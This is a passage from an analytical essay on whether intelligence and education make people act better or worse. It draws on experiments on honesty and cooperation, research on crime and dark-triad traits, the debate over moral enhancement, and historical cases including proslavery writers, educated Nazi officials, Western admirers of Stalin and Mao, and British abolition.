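Two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) reached different conclusions. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies and found 17% more cooperation when researchers encouraged people to rely on intuition, though only in games where cooperating could not benefit them. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which they could no longer detect after excluding six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. People asked to follow their feelings may guess that the researchers want them to be generous. Overall, there is little reason to believe that stopping to think makes people either selfish or generous.

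### Honesty

Researchers can measure dishonesty by letting people roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, and one in six should be a six.

Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, tried this with 427 Israeli soldiers, who could leave their base half an hour earlier for each point they reported. Soldiers whose army entrance scores were high enough for officer training reported an average of 3.5, and the others reported 4.2. But the entrance score combines ability with schooling and, for men, an interview, so Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment in a shopping mall with 156 civilians. They paid the civilians in cash and tested them with 12 pattern puzzles.

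| Puzzles solved | People | Average roll reported | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 40 | 4.98 | 48% |
| 10 | 28 | 4.50 | 21% |
| 11 | 43 | 3.65 | 12% |
| 12 | 45 | 3.78 | 11% |

Everyone had the same reason to lie, but people who solved fewer than 10 puzzles inflated their reports by about 1.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for those who solved 11 or 12. The correction claim predicts this pattern for self-interest. Income and university education did not explain the difference.

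The more able participants may still have had selfish reasons to tell the truth. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that these participants may have suspected a hidden camera, or realised that claiming a six would make them feel like cheats. Soldiers with high entrance scores reported fewer sixes than expected by chance. A soldier who left the base three hours early might have looked dishonest to the others, so some may have given up free time they had honestly earned to protect their reputation.

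The result may also depend on how people can cheat. The gain from reporting a six is obvious, while the drawback takes some thought to see. Ruffle and Tobol acknowledge that if the drawback were obvious and the opportunity to cheat hard to spot, able people might cheat more. They also cite a Danish experiment in which people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were more likely to cheat. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied over 10,000 American children and estimated that intelligence correlated at −0.50 to −0.60 with deception in general. But many of their tests gave children a chance to cheat at schoolwork, and a child who knows the answers has less reason to copy them.

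The experiments on honesty also provide evidence on whether people need self-control to tell the truth or to lie. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) scanned the brains of 40 people who were looking for differences between pairs of pictures. Participants earned money whenever they said they had found three differences, without having to point them out. Some pairs had only one or two, so the researchers knew when someone was lying. On average, participants cheated on 26% of these pairs, but a few hardly ever cheated and a few nearly always did.

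The researchers looked at brain regions that people use for cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response and act on a different aim. In people who cheated often, these regions were more active when they told the truth. In people who were usually honest, greater activity in one of these regions was associated with a higher chance of cheating. People seem to have needed control to act against their habit, whether that habit was cheating or honesty.

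Forty people is a small sample, and a brain region can be active for many reasons. But a Society for Neuroscience news release describes a later experiment by the same team that measured brainwaves and found a similar pattern. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* reports that stress made frequent cheats cheat more. It also made honest people slightly more honest, although this second effect mostly disappeared when the researchers included the most extreme participants. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022) reports that in two of three experiments, people lied less about die rolls when they also had to remember long strings of letters, as one would expect if most of them were honest by habit and needed to concentrate to lie.

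Control is related to intelligence but isn't the same thing, so these experiments bear on the five claims only indirectly. They fit the service claim best, because people used control for both honest and dishonest aims. Speer and colleagues did not find that control strengthens whichever motive already dominates, as amplification predicts, or that it makes everyone more honest, as correction predicts. Their results also count somewhat against entrenchment, since control helped people depart from their usual conduct. The experiments could not test independence, because they did not compare people of different ability.

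### Crime, income and the risk of being caught

More intelligent people commit fewer crimes, at least as measured by convictions. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, tested at about 18 for conscription, with their convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction, and controlling for their parents' socioeconomic position hardly weakened the link.

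But families differ in ways that such records miss, so Frisell and his colleagues also compared full brothers, and found the link only about half as strong. Something that brothers share, such as their upbringing or some of their genes, therefore seems to explain much of the link in the general population. The rest may come from ability itself, or from something else that differs between brothers.

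Clever criminals may also be better at avoiding arrest. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in 1988 by asking New Zealand teenagers about their own offences. Those whose offences the police had not detected had about the same average IQ as those the police had caught, and both groups scored lower than teenagers who reported little or no delinquency. So the link between lower IQ and delinquency among teenagers doesn't arise because clever offenders avoid getting caught. Avoiding detection may matter more for crimes such as fraud, which people in senior jobs have more chances to commit and more ways to hide.

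Schooling is another possible explanation. Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti (2004) studied American states that made children stay in school longer, and concluded that an extra year of schooling made a man less likely to be in prison later. A man who leaves school with qualifications can earn more from legal work and has more to lose by going to prison. If able people avoid crime mainly for this reason, they may want money as much as anyone else but have better ways to get it.

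### Callousness and cunning

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no support for the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to have the "dark triad" of traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration). It also found no support for the opposite idea, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they lack.

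*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) later drew on 143 studies. According to Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better decisions, the correlations between intelligence and dark triad traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the first meta-analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in the second. Even a correlation of 0.08 would mean that intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people in that trait.

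The averages hide a lot of variation between studies. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* mentions another meta-analysis that did link Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, and studies in which more psychopathic people scored lower on ability tests. Most of this research also relies on self-reports, and more intelligent people may be better at concealing that they manipulate others.

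A near-zero correlation shows that able people are about as likely as others to have callous motives, but not how they act on those motives. To test the amplification claim, researchers must check whether callousness leads to worse conduct in people of higher ability. Luna Muñoz and colleagues did this in 2008 with 100 boys in detention. The boys who had committed the most violence had both strong psychopathic traits and good verbal ability. This is some of the most direct evidence for amplification in conduct, but it comes from one small sample that could not include clever, callous boys who had stayed out of trouble.

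### Would it be dangerous to make people more intelligent?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that raising human intelligence without improving human motives would be dangerous. They pointed out that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. One driver can kill a crowd of people in a minute, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to make weapons that could kill millions, and a single person among them who wanted to do so would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

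Some invented figures show how this works. If *n* people could build such a weapon, and each has an independent chance *p* of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Let *p* be one in a million. If a thousand people have the knowledge, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the risk is about 63%. If the change that spread the knowledge also made each person half as likely to use it, the risk would still be about 39%. Persson and Savulescu therefore don't need to claim that intelligence makes people worse, and evidence that able people behave somewhat better on average does not refute them.

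They thought human sympathy evolved in small groups and is too weak towards strangers and future generations. They concluded that people should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including drugs or genetic changes if researchers can find safe ones.

The British philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning, through education and perhaps through enhancement, is the main route to better conduct. To act well, people have to know what their actions will do and whom they will affect, and strong feelings can mislead them. Batson's participants, for example, felt sympathy for a sick girl when they moved her ahead of children who needed treatment more urgently. Harris also argued that the world needs cleverer people to deal with threats such as disease, and that delay would lead to deaths. He objected that a drug that made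 people unable to do wrong would take away a freedom that gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so a treatment that made someone kinder need not make them less free.

Persson and Savulescu also replied that people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. Most people in rich countries know that a donation could save a child's life, and most give little. The research on the dark triad supports their reply, since it gives no reason to expect cleverer people to have kinder motives. Harris can answer that people may behave better even if their motives stay the same, as the high scorers did in the repeated game. But those students cooperated because they would meet the same partner again. The prospect of another meeting would not restrain someone who wanted to destroy everything, or who did not expect to survive.

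Both sides have to be careful in drawing conclusions from differences between people alive today. An able woman may stay honest partly because she has a good job to lose, and she may have got that job by outscoring the other applicants on a test. If everyone's ability rose by the same amount, she would still get the job and they still wouldn't.

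## How have educated people served the aims of their groups?

The experiments on honesty and cooperation lasted about an hour and involved small rewards. In politics, educated people have served far worse aims for years. Anyone who thinks intelligence amplifies bad motives can point to the scholars who defended American slavery, the lawyers and historians who ran Nazi Germany's security police, and the Western writers who praised Stalin and Mao. Their intelligence may have given their groups better methods or excuses, or it may only have got them into positions where they could do harm.

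### The learned defence of slavery

In August 1831 Nat Turner and other enslaved people in Virginia rose against their owners and killed about 55 white people. The following January the state's House of Delegates debated whether to end slavery gradually, and voted 73 to 58 against acting. Thomas Dew, a planter's son who taught history and political economy at the College of William and Mary, then published a long review of the debate.

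Much of Dew's case was arithmetic. He valued Virginia's 470,000 enslaved people at $200 each, or $94 million, nearly a third of the state's wealth in people, land and houses. Some delegates had wanted the state to buy enough enslaved people each year to offset the growth in their population, and send them to Africa. Dew put that growth at 6,000 people a year, who would cost $1.2 million to buy and another $180,000 to transport. He also argued that a guaranteed buyer would push up prices and encourage owners to raise more slaves for sale. His case was hard to answer for anyone who agreed that owners must be paid, but it left out what enslaved people would gain by being free.

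Drew Gilpin Faust's collection *The Ideology of Slavery* (1981) includes Dew's essay and six later defences of slavery. Many southern leaders of Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they didn't know how to end. As abolitionists in the North attacked it more fiercely, southern writers made stronger claims in its favour. In 1837 John C. Calhoun, a Yale graduate and former vice-president who owned a cotton plantation, told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". He argued that every wealthy society had lived off other people's labour, and that the South looked after its labourers better than European poorhouses looked after theirs.

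Others found support in religion and science. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister, pointed out that the biblical patriarchs owned slaves and that Jesus never forbade it. Josiah Nott, a doctor in Alabama, claimed that black and white people had separate origins. Henry Hughes, a Mississippi lawyer, denied that the South had slavery. He called the system "warranteeism", because masters guaranteed their workers a living.

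George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, went further in *Sociology for the South* (1854). He used British accounts of factory life to argue that free workers were worse off than slaves, since an employer could dismiss them when they fell ill or grew old. He concluded that slavery would suit many white workers too, which few slaveholders were willing to say.

These arguments don't fit together. Nott's depends on race and Fitzhugh's doesn't, and if Nott was right about the origin of the races, Genesis was wrong, which would weaken Stringfellow's argument from the Bible. One would expect such conflicts if the writers had started from the conclusion and looked for reasons afterwards, like the lawyer in Haidt's account of moral judgement. The conflicts don't prove that they did, because people can also reach a true conclusion through incompatible arguments.

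Most of these writers had an obvious stake in slavery. James Henry Hammond, another author in Faust's collection, was a schoolteacher's son who married an heiress and came to own more than 300 people. But Faust found a second motive when she studied Hammond and four of his friends in *A Sacred Circle* (1977). The five men complained that planters had no respect for learning, and defending slavery gave them a way to show that the South needed its thinkers. Property can't explain everything, either. The historian Larry Tise found that many clergymen who defended slavery in print came from the North or had studied there.

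Here, intelligence was mainly used to justify slavery. Planters kept people enslaved through law and violence, and could have done so without Fitzhugh. Such arguments may have helped keep the support of the roughly three quarters of white southern families who owned no slaves, but those families also had their own motives. Some hoped to buy slaves one day, many feared another revolt, and even the poorest ranked above black people. Farmers who had never read Dew could be as determined to keep slavery as those who had.

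Education didn't reliably lead people to defend slavery. Fitzhugh, who defended it, had little formal schooling. Cassius Clay came from one of Kentucky's largest slaveholding families and, like Calhoun, went to Yale. He heard an abolitionist speak there and later freed the enslaved people he had inherited. The growing number of proslavery arguments shows that able people could defend slavery at length, but not that they were more committed to it than their neighbours were.

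### Graduates in the Nazi security service

On 20 January 1942, fifteen officials met in a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten of them had attended university and eight had doctorates, though a doctorate in law or philosophy was much easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Some accounts list only seven doctorates, probably because the minutes omit one man's title.

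The five who had not been to university included the three men most responsible for the meeting. Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Reich Security Main Office, called the meeting. Heinrich Müller, who ran the Gestapo (the secret police) and had not finished secondary school, worked under him, and Adolf Eichmann wrote the minutes. Most of the men with doctorates came from government offices, where a law degree was the normal way into a senior post.

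German forces had already shot hundreds of thousands of Jews by then, so the killing didn't begin with these lawyers. Heydrich needed the other offices to cooperate, and the lawyers' training helped with that. At two further meetings that year, officials discussed what to do with people who had both Jewish and non-Jewish grandparents, whether to sterilise them, and how to force couples in mixed marriages to divorce. The Propaganda Ministry worried about how the Vatican would react. Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe the ministries as organising genocide like any other administrative task. The officials supplied better means, and they could do so because they held office.

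Their motives are harder to establish. Seven of the fifteen joined the Nazi Party before Hitler came to power in 1933, when membership was still risky. Five joined soon afterwards, which Jasch and Kreutzmüller attribute to opportunism, and three joined only after the party lifted a ban on new members in 1937. But someone who joins for his career can come to believe later. Heydrich joined the SS, the party's elite paramilitary force, after failing to make a career elsewhere, and became a radical once inside.

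The German historian Michael Wildt studied a larger group, 221 leaders of Heydrich's office. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*, an article adapted from his work, says that two thirds had been to university and nearly one third had doctorates. The figure of 50% sometimes given seems to be the share of the university-educated leaders who had doctorates. About 60% of the leaders came from the lower middle class, and most had more education than their parents. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), a summary of Wildt's study, adds that almost all of the leaders served in the killing squads in the occupied territories.

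Wildt thinks most of these men were driven mainly by conviction. As students they had joined far-right groups that wanted to expel Jewish professors, and they admired action more than scholarship. Some, including two respected doctors, Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann, gave up a good living to join the SS. But career mattered too. Arminger (1984) notes that from 1925 German students could hardly find work, and many put off finishing their degrees. In *Knowing No Limits*, a review of Wildt's book, Arndt (2007) mentions a group of right-wing students in Leipzig who still opposed the Nazis in 1933. Some of them later had careers in Heydrich's office.

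Wildt also stresses that the office had no legal limits, and he followed its staff after the war to see what they did without it. Hans Rössner had run its section for culture and had written a dissertation attacking Jewish influence on a circle of German poets. He later became publishing director at the firm that published the Jewish philosopher Hannah Arendt in Germany. He was always courteous to her, though he tried to keep the word "Jewess" out of one of her titles, and she never learned who he had been. Men like Rössner were as intelligent in 1955 as in 1942, and Wildt doubts that their opinions had changed much, but their employers now allowed and rewarded different things.

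The historian Christian Ingrao, who studied 80 graduates in the SS intelligence service in *Believe and Destroy*, gives belief an even larger role. According to Roche's *'An Uncompromising Generation' in a French Impressionist Key*, Ingrao argues that these men had grown up with propaganda about a "world of enemies" and saw the murder of Jews as self-defence. They also hoped to build a purely German society in the conquered East. Educated officers helped justify the killing and also made it easier for their men to shoot civilians. They had the men work in shifts or assigned two riflemen to each victim, so that nobody had to feel solely responsible.

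Neither of two reviewers fully accepts Ingrao's account. Roche complains that Ingrao speculates too much, using words like "doubtless". Mieszkowski (2013), in *The Banality of Intellect*, points out that 80% of the group joined the service between 1934 and 1938, when its power and budget were growing, and that only about half had been active in the party before joining the SS. He thinks the book leaves open whether they believed in Nazism or went along with it for their careers. Either motive would have led them to act the same way, so their conduct can't settle the question.

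Men with little education killed for similar reasons. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a reserve police battalion of mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of a Polish village, but offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward, though more dropped out once the shooting started. Browning thinks most of the rest didn't want to look weak or leave the work to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, another historian, thinks they killed because they hated Jews. If Browning is right, the wish for acceptance was enough to make most of them kill, without any advanced reasoning.

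### Admirers of Stalin and Mao

Writers who praised communist rule from abroad held no office under it and usually had little money to gain. The sociologist Paul Hollander described their visits to the Soviet Union, China and Cuba in *Political Pilgrims* (1981). Their hosts gave them banquets, interpreters and tours of model farms and prisons, and treated them as more important than they felt at home. But Hollander thought the tours persuaded the visitors mainly because they had already lost faith in their own societies and were looking for a better one.

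Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British social reformers who had helped found the London School of Economics, published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* in 1935. They relied heavily on official documents and played down a famine that had killed more than five million people. They removed the question mark from the title in a new edition in 1937, during Stalin's purges.

Evidence of the famine was available to anyone who looked for it. In March 1933 the playwright George Bernard Shaw and twenty other visitors wrote to the Manchester Guardian denying that they had seen hardship in the Soviet Union. Later that month the same newspaper printed reports from the famine districts by Malcolm Muggeridge, a Cambridge graduate who was married to Beatrice Webb's niece and had gone to Moscow as an admirer of the regime. He had much the same friends, politics and level of education as the Webbs, but he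 had travelled to the famine districts by train without permission.

George Orwell criticised Stalin's admirers at the time and thought education made them more gullible. In *Notes on Nationalism* (1945) he mentioned a rumour that American troops had come to Europe to crush an English revolution, and remarked that "no ordinary man could be such a fool". He attributed such beliefs to a habit of identifying with a nation or cause and caring above all about its prestige. An English intellectual who was too sophisticated to be patriotic about England could be patriotic about Russia instead. This combines the wish to belong with the wish for status, which is gained through the group.

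Orwell's description is good, but he offered no evidence that ordinary people were less foolish. The French Communist Party won more than a quarter of the vote in November 1946, much of it from industrial workers. Bookish people had more elaborate reasons for admiring Stalin, and they left a written record that later critics can quote.

The French essayist Samuel Fitoussi, in *Why intellectuals fail*, tries to explain why educated people should be especially prone to such mistakes. His argument has four steps:

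1. A baker who is wrong about bread loses customers. An intellectual who is wrong about an economic system loses little, because the results come late, fall on other people and are open to dispute.
2. His reputation therefore depends on whether his colleagues like his ideas.
3. His colleagues, friends and readers tend to share his politics, so if he changes his mind he may lose all of them at once. An engineer works with people of many opinions and risks less.
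4. The longer he has defended an idea in public, the more humiliating it becomes to give it up.

One of Fitoussi's examples is Jean-Paul Sartre, who predicted in 1954 that by 1960 the Soviet standard of living would be 30–40% higher than the French. It fell far short of that, but he remained France's most celebrated thinker. Another is Patrick Ruel, a journalist at the left-wing newspaper Libération, who welcomed the Khmer Rouge's victory in Cambodia in April 1975. In March 1977, when the regime had already killed a large part of the population, he was still dismissing refugees' accounts of it as theatre.

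Bénabou and Tirole's model implies that a mistaken political opinion does almost no harm to the voter who holds it, whatever their ability, so the first step doesn't set intellectuals apart. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which is about social circles rather than intelligence. A miner in a communist mining town who criticised Stalin could also have lost his friends. If Fitoussi is right, intellectuals are biased because their work and friendships depend on their opinions, and a less able person in the same position would be biased too.

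Fitoussi writes as a polemicist, and this affects how he uses evidence. Nearly all his targets are on the left, although his theory applies equally to essayists whose readers enjoy attacks on the left. He says experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock forecast world events less accurately than average citizens. But the non-experts Tetlock tested were Berkeley undergraduates, and Fitoussi admits in a footnote that they did worse than random guessing. He also says that Simon Leys, a Belgian scholar who exposed Mao's violence in the 1970s, lost any chance of an academic career. Leys may have lost one in Paris, but he taught Chinese literature at Australian universities for more than twenty years.

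Dissent can also help a person's career. Several publishers turned down Orwell's *Animal Farm* in 1944, partly because Britain and the Soviet Union were allies, but the book made him famous after it appeared the following year. Sartre's old friend and fellow student Raymond Aron came first in the national philosophy examination in 1928, the year Sartre failed it. Aron spent much of his career criticising French admirers of the Soviet Union. He lost friends over it, but he became a professor at the Sorbonne and a leading columnist.

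Some intellectuals did eventually change their views. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Sartre condemned the invasion, and the British Communist Party lost about a quarter of its members, including several of its best-known historians. This counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment claim, although the historians had taken a long time to leave. Because the claim is about the difference between more and less educated people, it would help to know whether less educated members left sooner.

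### What a fair comparison would need

All these people are famous for the cause they served. If we choose cases by their outcome and then notice that the people in them were educated, we learn little about what education does.

Suppose a ministry has 400 officials who are graduates and 100 who aren't. A new minister asks for help with a criminal scheme, and 40 graduates and 10 of the others agree. That is one in ten of each group, so education made no difference. A historian who studied only the 50 who agreed might think it had, because 80% of them had degrees. To judge whether the share of people with doctorates at Wannsee was unusual, we would have to compare it with the share at a meeting of the same ministries about, say, food supplies. Governments recruit graduates whatever they intend to do, and the Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg had law degrees too.

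Such a sample also leaves out the people who refused. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who earned his doctorate at 21, joined the resistance, and the regime hanged him. Kurt Huber, a professor in Munich, was executed for helping students write leaflets against the war. Georg Elser, who nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in November 1939, was a carpenter with only basic schooling.

Germany's records allow a better comparison. *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, 2026) analyses membership records for about 11 million people, nearly everyone who joined the Nazi Party. Early members were mostly middle-class men, but as the party grew, its members came to resemble the rest of the population. SS members remained younger and better educated, partly because the SS required educational qualifications for its higher ranks. The National Interest's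 *The Truth About Hitler's Army* reports that 40% of party members in the political scientist Jürgen Falter's sample were working class. White-collar professionals and civil servants joined in disproportionate numbers after Hitler took power. By then civil servants worked for a Nazi government, so their jobs may explain their joining as much as their education does.

In *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, Blum and de Bromhead (2017) use army records on 13,962 soldiers from western Germany to compare members of the Nazi Party and the SS with non-members. They adjust for religion, age, place of residence and father's occupation. Their estimates imply that men with advanced schooling had about 1.8 times the odds of belonging to the party compared with men with basic schooling. But they tested each level of schooling only against men with no qualifications, who made up less than 2% of the sample,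 and found no significant difference for either the party or the SS. The records also exclude officers, and therefore many of the best-educated men.

Religion had a clearer effect. Catholics' odds of belonging to the party were about half those of Protestants, and their odds of belonging to the SS were less than a third. A man's community seems to have mattered at least as much as his years at school. That fits Bosshart and colleagues' finding that new members tended to come from towns, workplaces and families that already had members. They also used a language model to sort the reasons for joining that 580 members gave in autobiographies written in 1934. Social belonging appeared in 53% and antisemitism in 26%. But these men had entered a prize competition for early supporters, and may have preferred to write about comradeship.

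Blum and de Bromhead also found that party members were more likely than non-members to have trained for a better job than their father's, usually before they joined. Once they accounted for this early rise, they detected no further advance from membership. So the party seems to have attracted men who were already rising, as we would expect if people who want status look for organisations that offer it. The records can't show whether these men were unusually ambitious or unusually able.

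Testing the amplification claim would also require measuring the motive and seeing whether it made more difference among educated people than among others. The 1832 vote in Virginia might allow this comparison. Historians know how the 131 delegates voted, and tax and census records show how many people were owned by many of the delegates. Delegates from the western counties, where there were few slaves, mostly voted for action against slavery, and those from the east mostly voted against it, so interest clearly mattered. If slaveholders who had been to college opposed emancipation more solidly than other slaveholders, and college made no such difference among delegates who owned no slaves, that would be real support for the amplification claim. But college-educated slaveholders probably owned more people than other slaveholders, so one would have to compare men with equally large fortunes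 at stake.

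## Has moral argument moved people against their own interests?

In 1833, the year after Virginia's delegates voted to leave slavery alone, the British Parliament voted to end it in the Caribbean and most of the rest of the empire. Nearly 1.5 million people had signed petitions demanding this, although slavery had made Britain a great deal of money. The correction claim implies that reasoning sometimes reduces the effect of self-interest on a large scale, and British abolition is probably the best place to look for an example.

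### Reasons that reach further than intended

The philosopher Peter Singer explained in *The expanding circle* (1981) how reasoning could move people against their own interests. He thinks altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect relatives and members of one's community, and that reasoning has since extended it.

Suppose a farmer wants more than his share of a village's water. "Because I want it" will persuade nobody, since everyone else could say the same. So he says that large families need more water, and he has six children. If the village accepts this, he will have to give way to a neighbour who has seven. He has also agreed that need matters, and people in the next village have needs too. He can reply that they are outsiders, but they can say the same about him.

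Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it can't know where it will take them. He thinks it leads them to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, even if they didn't start with good motives. The farmer only wanted water, and he gave a reason because he needed others to agree. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning is for this kind of persuasion.

Something like this happened in Massachusetts. Its 1780 constitution declared that all men are "born free and equal", a principle Americans had been using mainly against Britain. The next year an enslaved woman, Elizabeth Freeman, sued for her freedom on that basis, and a jury freed her. Slavery in the state soon collapsed.

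Virginia's politicians had foreseen this. When a similar declaration came before them in 1776, some slaveholders objected, and the convention added that men have these rights "when they enter into a state of society", a phrase meant to exclude slaves. Enslaved people made up about two fifths of Virginia's population but only about a fiftieth of Massachusetts's. The Virginians stopped following the argument when it was about to become expensive for them, though they felt they needed an excuse.

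Singer's conclusion is also stronger than his argument supports. The rule that all parents should put their own children first is impartial, since it applies to everyone, but it doesn't give equal weight to everyone's interests. A review in The New York Review of Books points out that most people agree they must rescue a drowning child in front of them, but balk when the same principle requires them to give away most of their income to save distant children. They may balk out of self-interest, or because the principle is wrong. Until we know which, we can't treat their refusal as a failure of reasoning.

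### Rising test scores and falling violence

In his 2011 book on the decline of violence, the psychologist Steven Pinker applied the idea to history. He cited the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Big Think reports that scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as analogies and pattern puzzles. Pinker argues that people used to abstract thinking can more easily step back from their own point of view, and so treat others better. He calls some of the attitudes of earlier generations "moral stupidity".

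James Flynn, the philosopher the Flynn effect is named after, told a story that illustrates Pinker's point. He once asked his father, who was born in 1885 and had some racial prejudices, how he would feel if he woke up black. His father said it was the dumbest thing he had ever heard, because nobody had ever woken up black. He wouldn't consider the hypothetical, so an argument that depended on it couldn't persuade him.

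Pinker was cautious about this "moral Flynn effect", saying only that "the idea is not crazy". Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* goes further and claims that better abstract reasoning has improved people's moral reasoning.

The dates are a problem for both versions. European states abolished judicial torture, and Britain abolished slavery, long before the twentieth-century rise in scores. Scores were rising between 1914 and 1945, when some of the best-schooled countries fought the two world wars. Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s have scored lower than those born just before them, yet Norway's murder rate has fallen. Reasoning might still have helped, but violence and test scores have no simple relationship.

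Critics also doubt that violence has declined as much as Pinker thinks. According to a scholarly review of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he "prefers bad data to no data". The psychologist Robert Epstein, in a *Scientific American* book review, puts twentieth-century deaths from war-related violence at more than 175 million. Pinker answers that the world's population was also far larger, so each person's risk was lower than in many earlier periods.

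Pinker may be right about the trend, but he doesn't think human nature has improved. *Swords into Syllogisms*, in The New Atlantis, points out that he looks for outside forces that brought out people's better tendencies while the worse ones remained. On that account, people have the same motives as before but act on different ones.

### Thomas Clarkson's prize essay

The English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson first wrote about slavery to win a prize. In 1785 he was in his mid-twenties and preparing for a career in the church. He had won first prize for a Latin essay at Cambridge the year before, and he thought he would lose his reputation if he didn't win again. The vice-chancellor, who had preached against the slave trade, asked candidates whether it was right to enslave people against their will. Clarkson knew nothing about the subject and had only a few weeks to write the essay.

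He read the papers of a dead friend who had been in the trade, questioned officers who had served in the West Indies, and bought a book by the American Quaker Anthony Benezet after seeing it advertised in a newspaper. He had expected to enjoy putting the arguments together, but the facts kept him awake at night.

Thomas Clarkson won a Cambridge prize in 1785 for an essay against slavery. On the ride back to London he stopped several times and tried to persuade himself that what he had written couldn't be true. In Gilovich's terms, he was asking "Must I believe this?", and each time he went over his sources he concluded that he must. He sat down by the road in Hertfordshire and thought that if the essay was true, somebody ought to put an end to what it described.

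The following year he told a dinner party that he was ready to devote himself to the cause. He woke up the next morning worried about what he had promised and went into the woods to think it over. He soon got past the practical difficulties, but he worried longer about his career in the church. He was already a deacon, his connections gave him excellent prospects, and, as he put it, "I had ambition." After more than two hours he decided to give that career up.

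Clarkson then spent years collecting evidence. He and a friend worked out from the crew lists of Liverpool slave ships that more than half the sailors did not come back with their ships, and that about a fifth of those employed died. These figures were useful because defenders of the trade called it a training ground for the navy. Clarkson had been moved by what happened to Africans, but he didn't expect that to move every member of Parliament.

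Clarkson published this account in 1808, after Parliament had banned the trade, when he had every reason to make himself look good. But if that had been his aim, he would hardly have stressed that he began by trying to win a prize. He did become famous, and a cynic could say that he exchanged one route to fame for another. In 1786, though, seeking a bishopric was a much safer route than joining a campaign that hardly anyone had heard of.

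His story is good evidence that an inquiry that starts from a wish for status can end up defeating that wish. It can't show how often this happens. Other students wrote essays on the same question and aren't known to have given up their careers.

### What abolition cost Britain

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to make other countries give it up too. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in this effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78% of national income a year. For comparison, Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor in the late twentieth century, gave about 1%.

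| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Total given | 1.78% |

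The items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. Either way, most of the total is business Britain would have done if it had kept the trade, and nobody can know exactly how much. Government spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14%.

But Britain did make a real sacrifice. Its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and only 15% in 1850. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), patrols against the slave trade took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people, but at best they reduced the trade only modestly. The big fall came after Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain much of the credit for that too, since British warships had just entered Brazilian harbours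 and burned slave ships.

British people knew roughly what they were giving up, because the slave owners' allies kept telling them. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected its end to reduce their sales to Africa. If the losses had been spread evenly, a cutler who earned £50 a year would have lost about 18 shillings of it.

But that overstates what he gave up by signing. As with Bénabou and Tirole's voter, one more name on a petition hardly changed the outcome, so he could follow his conscience while sacrificing almost nothing. A better test is whether people gave up something that depended on their own choice. Clarkson thought that about 300,000 people stopped using West Indian sugar in the early 1790s. That is an impressive number for a boycott, though giving up sugar is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

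### Did abolition pay?

The historian Eric Williams denied that Britain had sacrificed much. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the profits of slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution, but that the West Indian colonies declined after the United States became independent. Their planters produced too much sugar and relied on a protected British market. Manufacturers who wanted free trade came to see the planters as an obstacle. Williams respected some abolitionists but thought they succeeded because powerful people no longer needed slavery.

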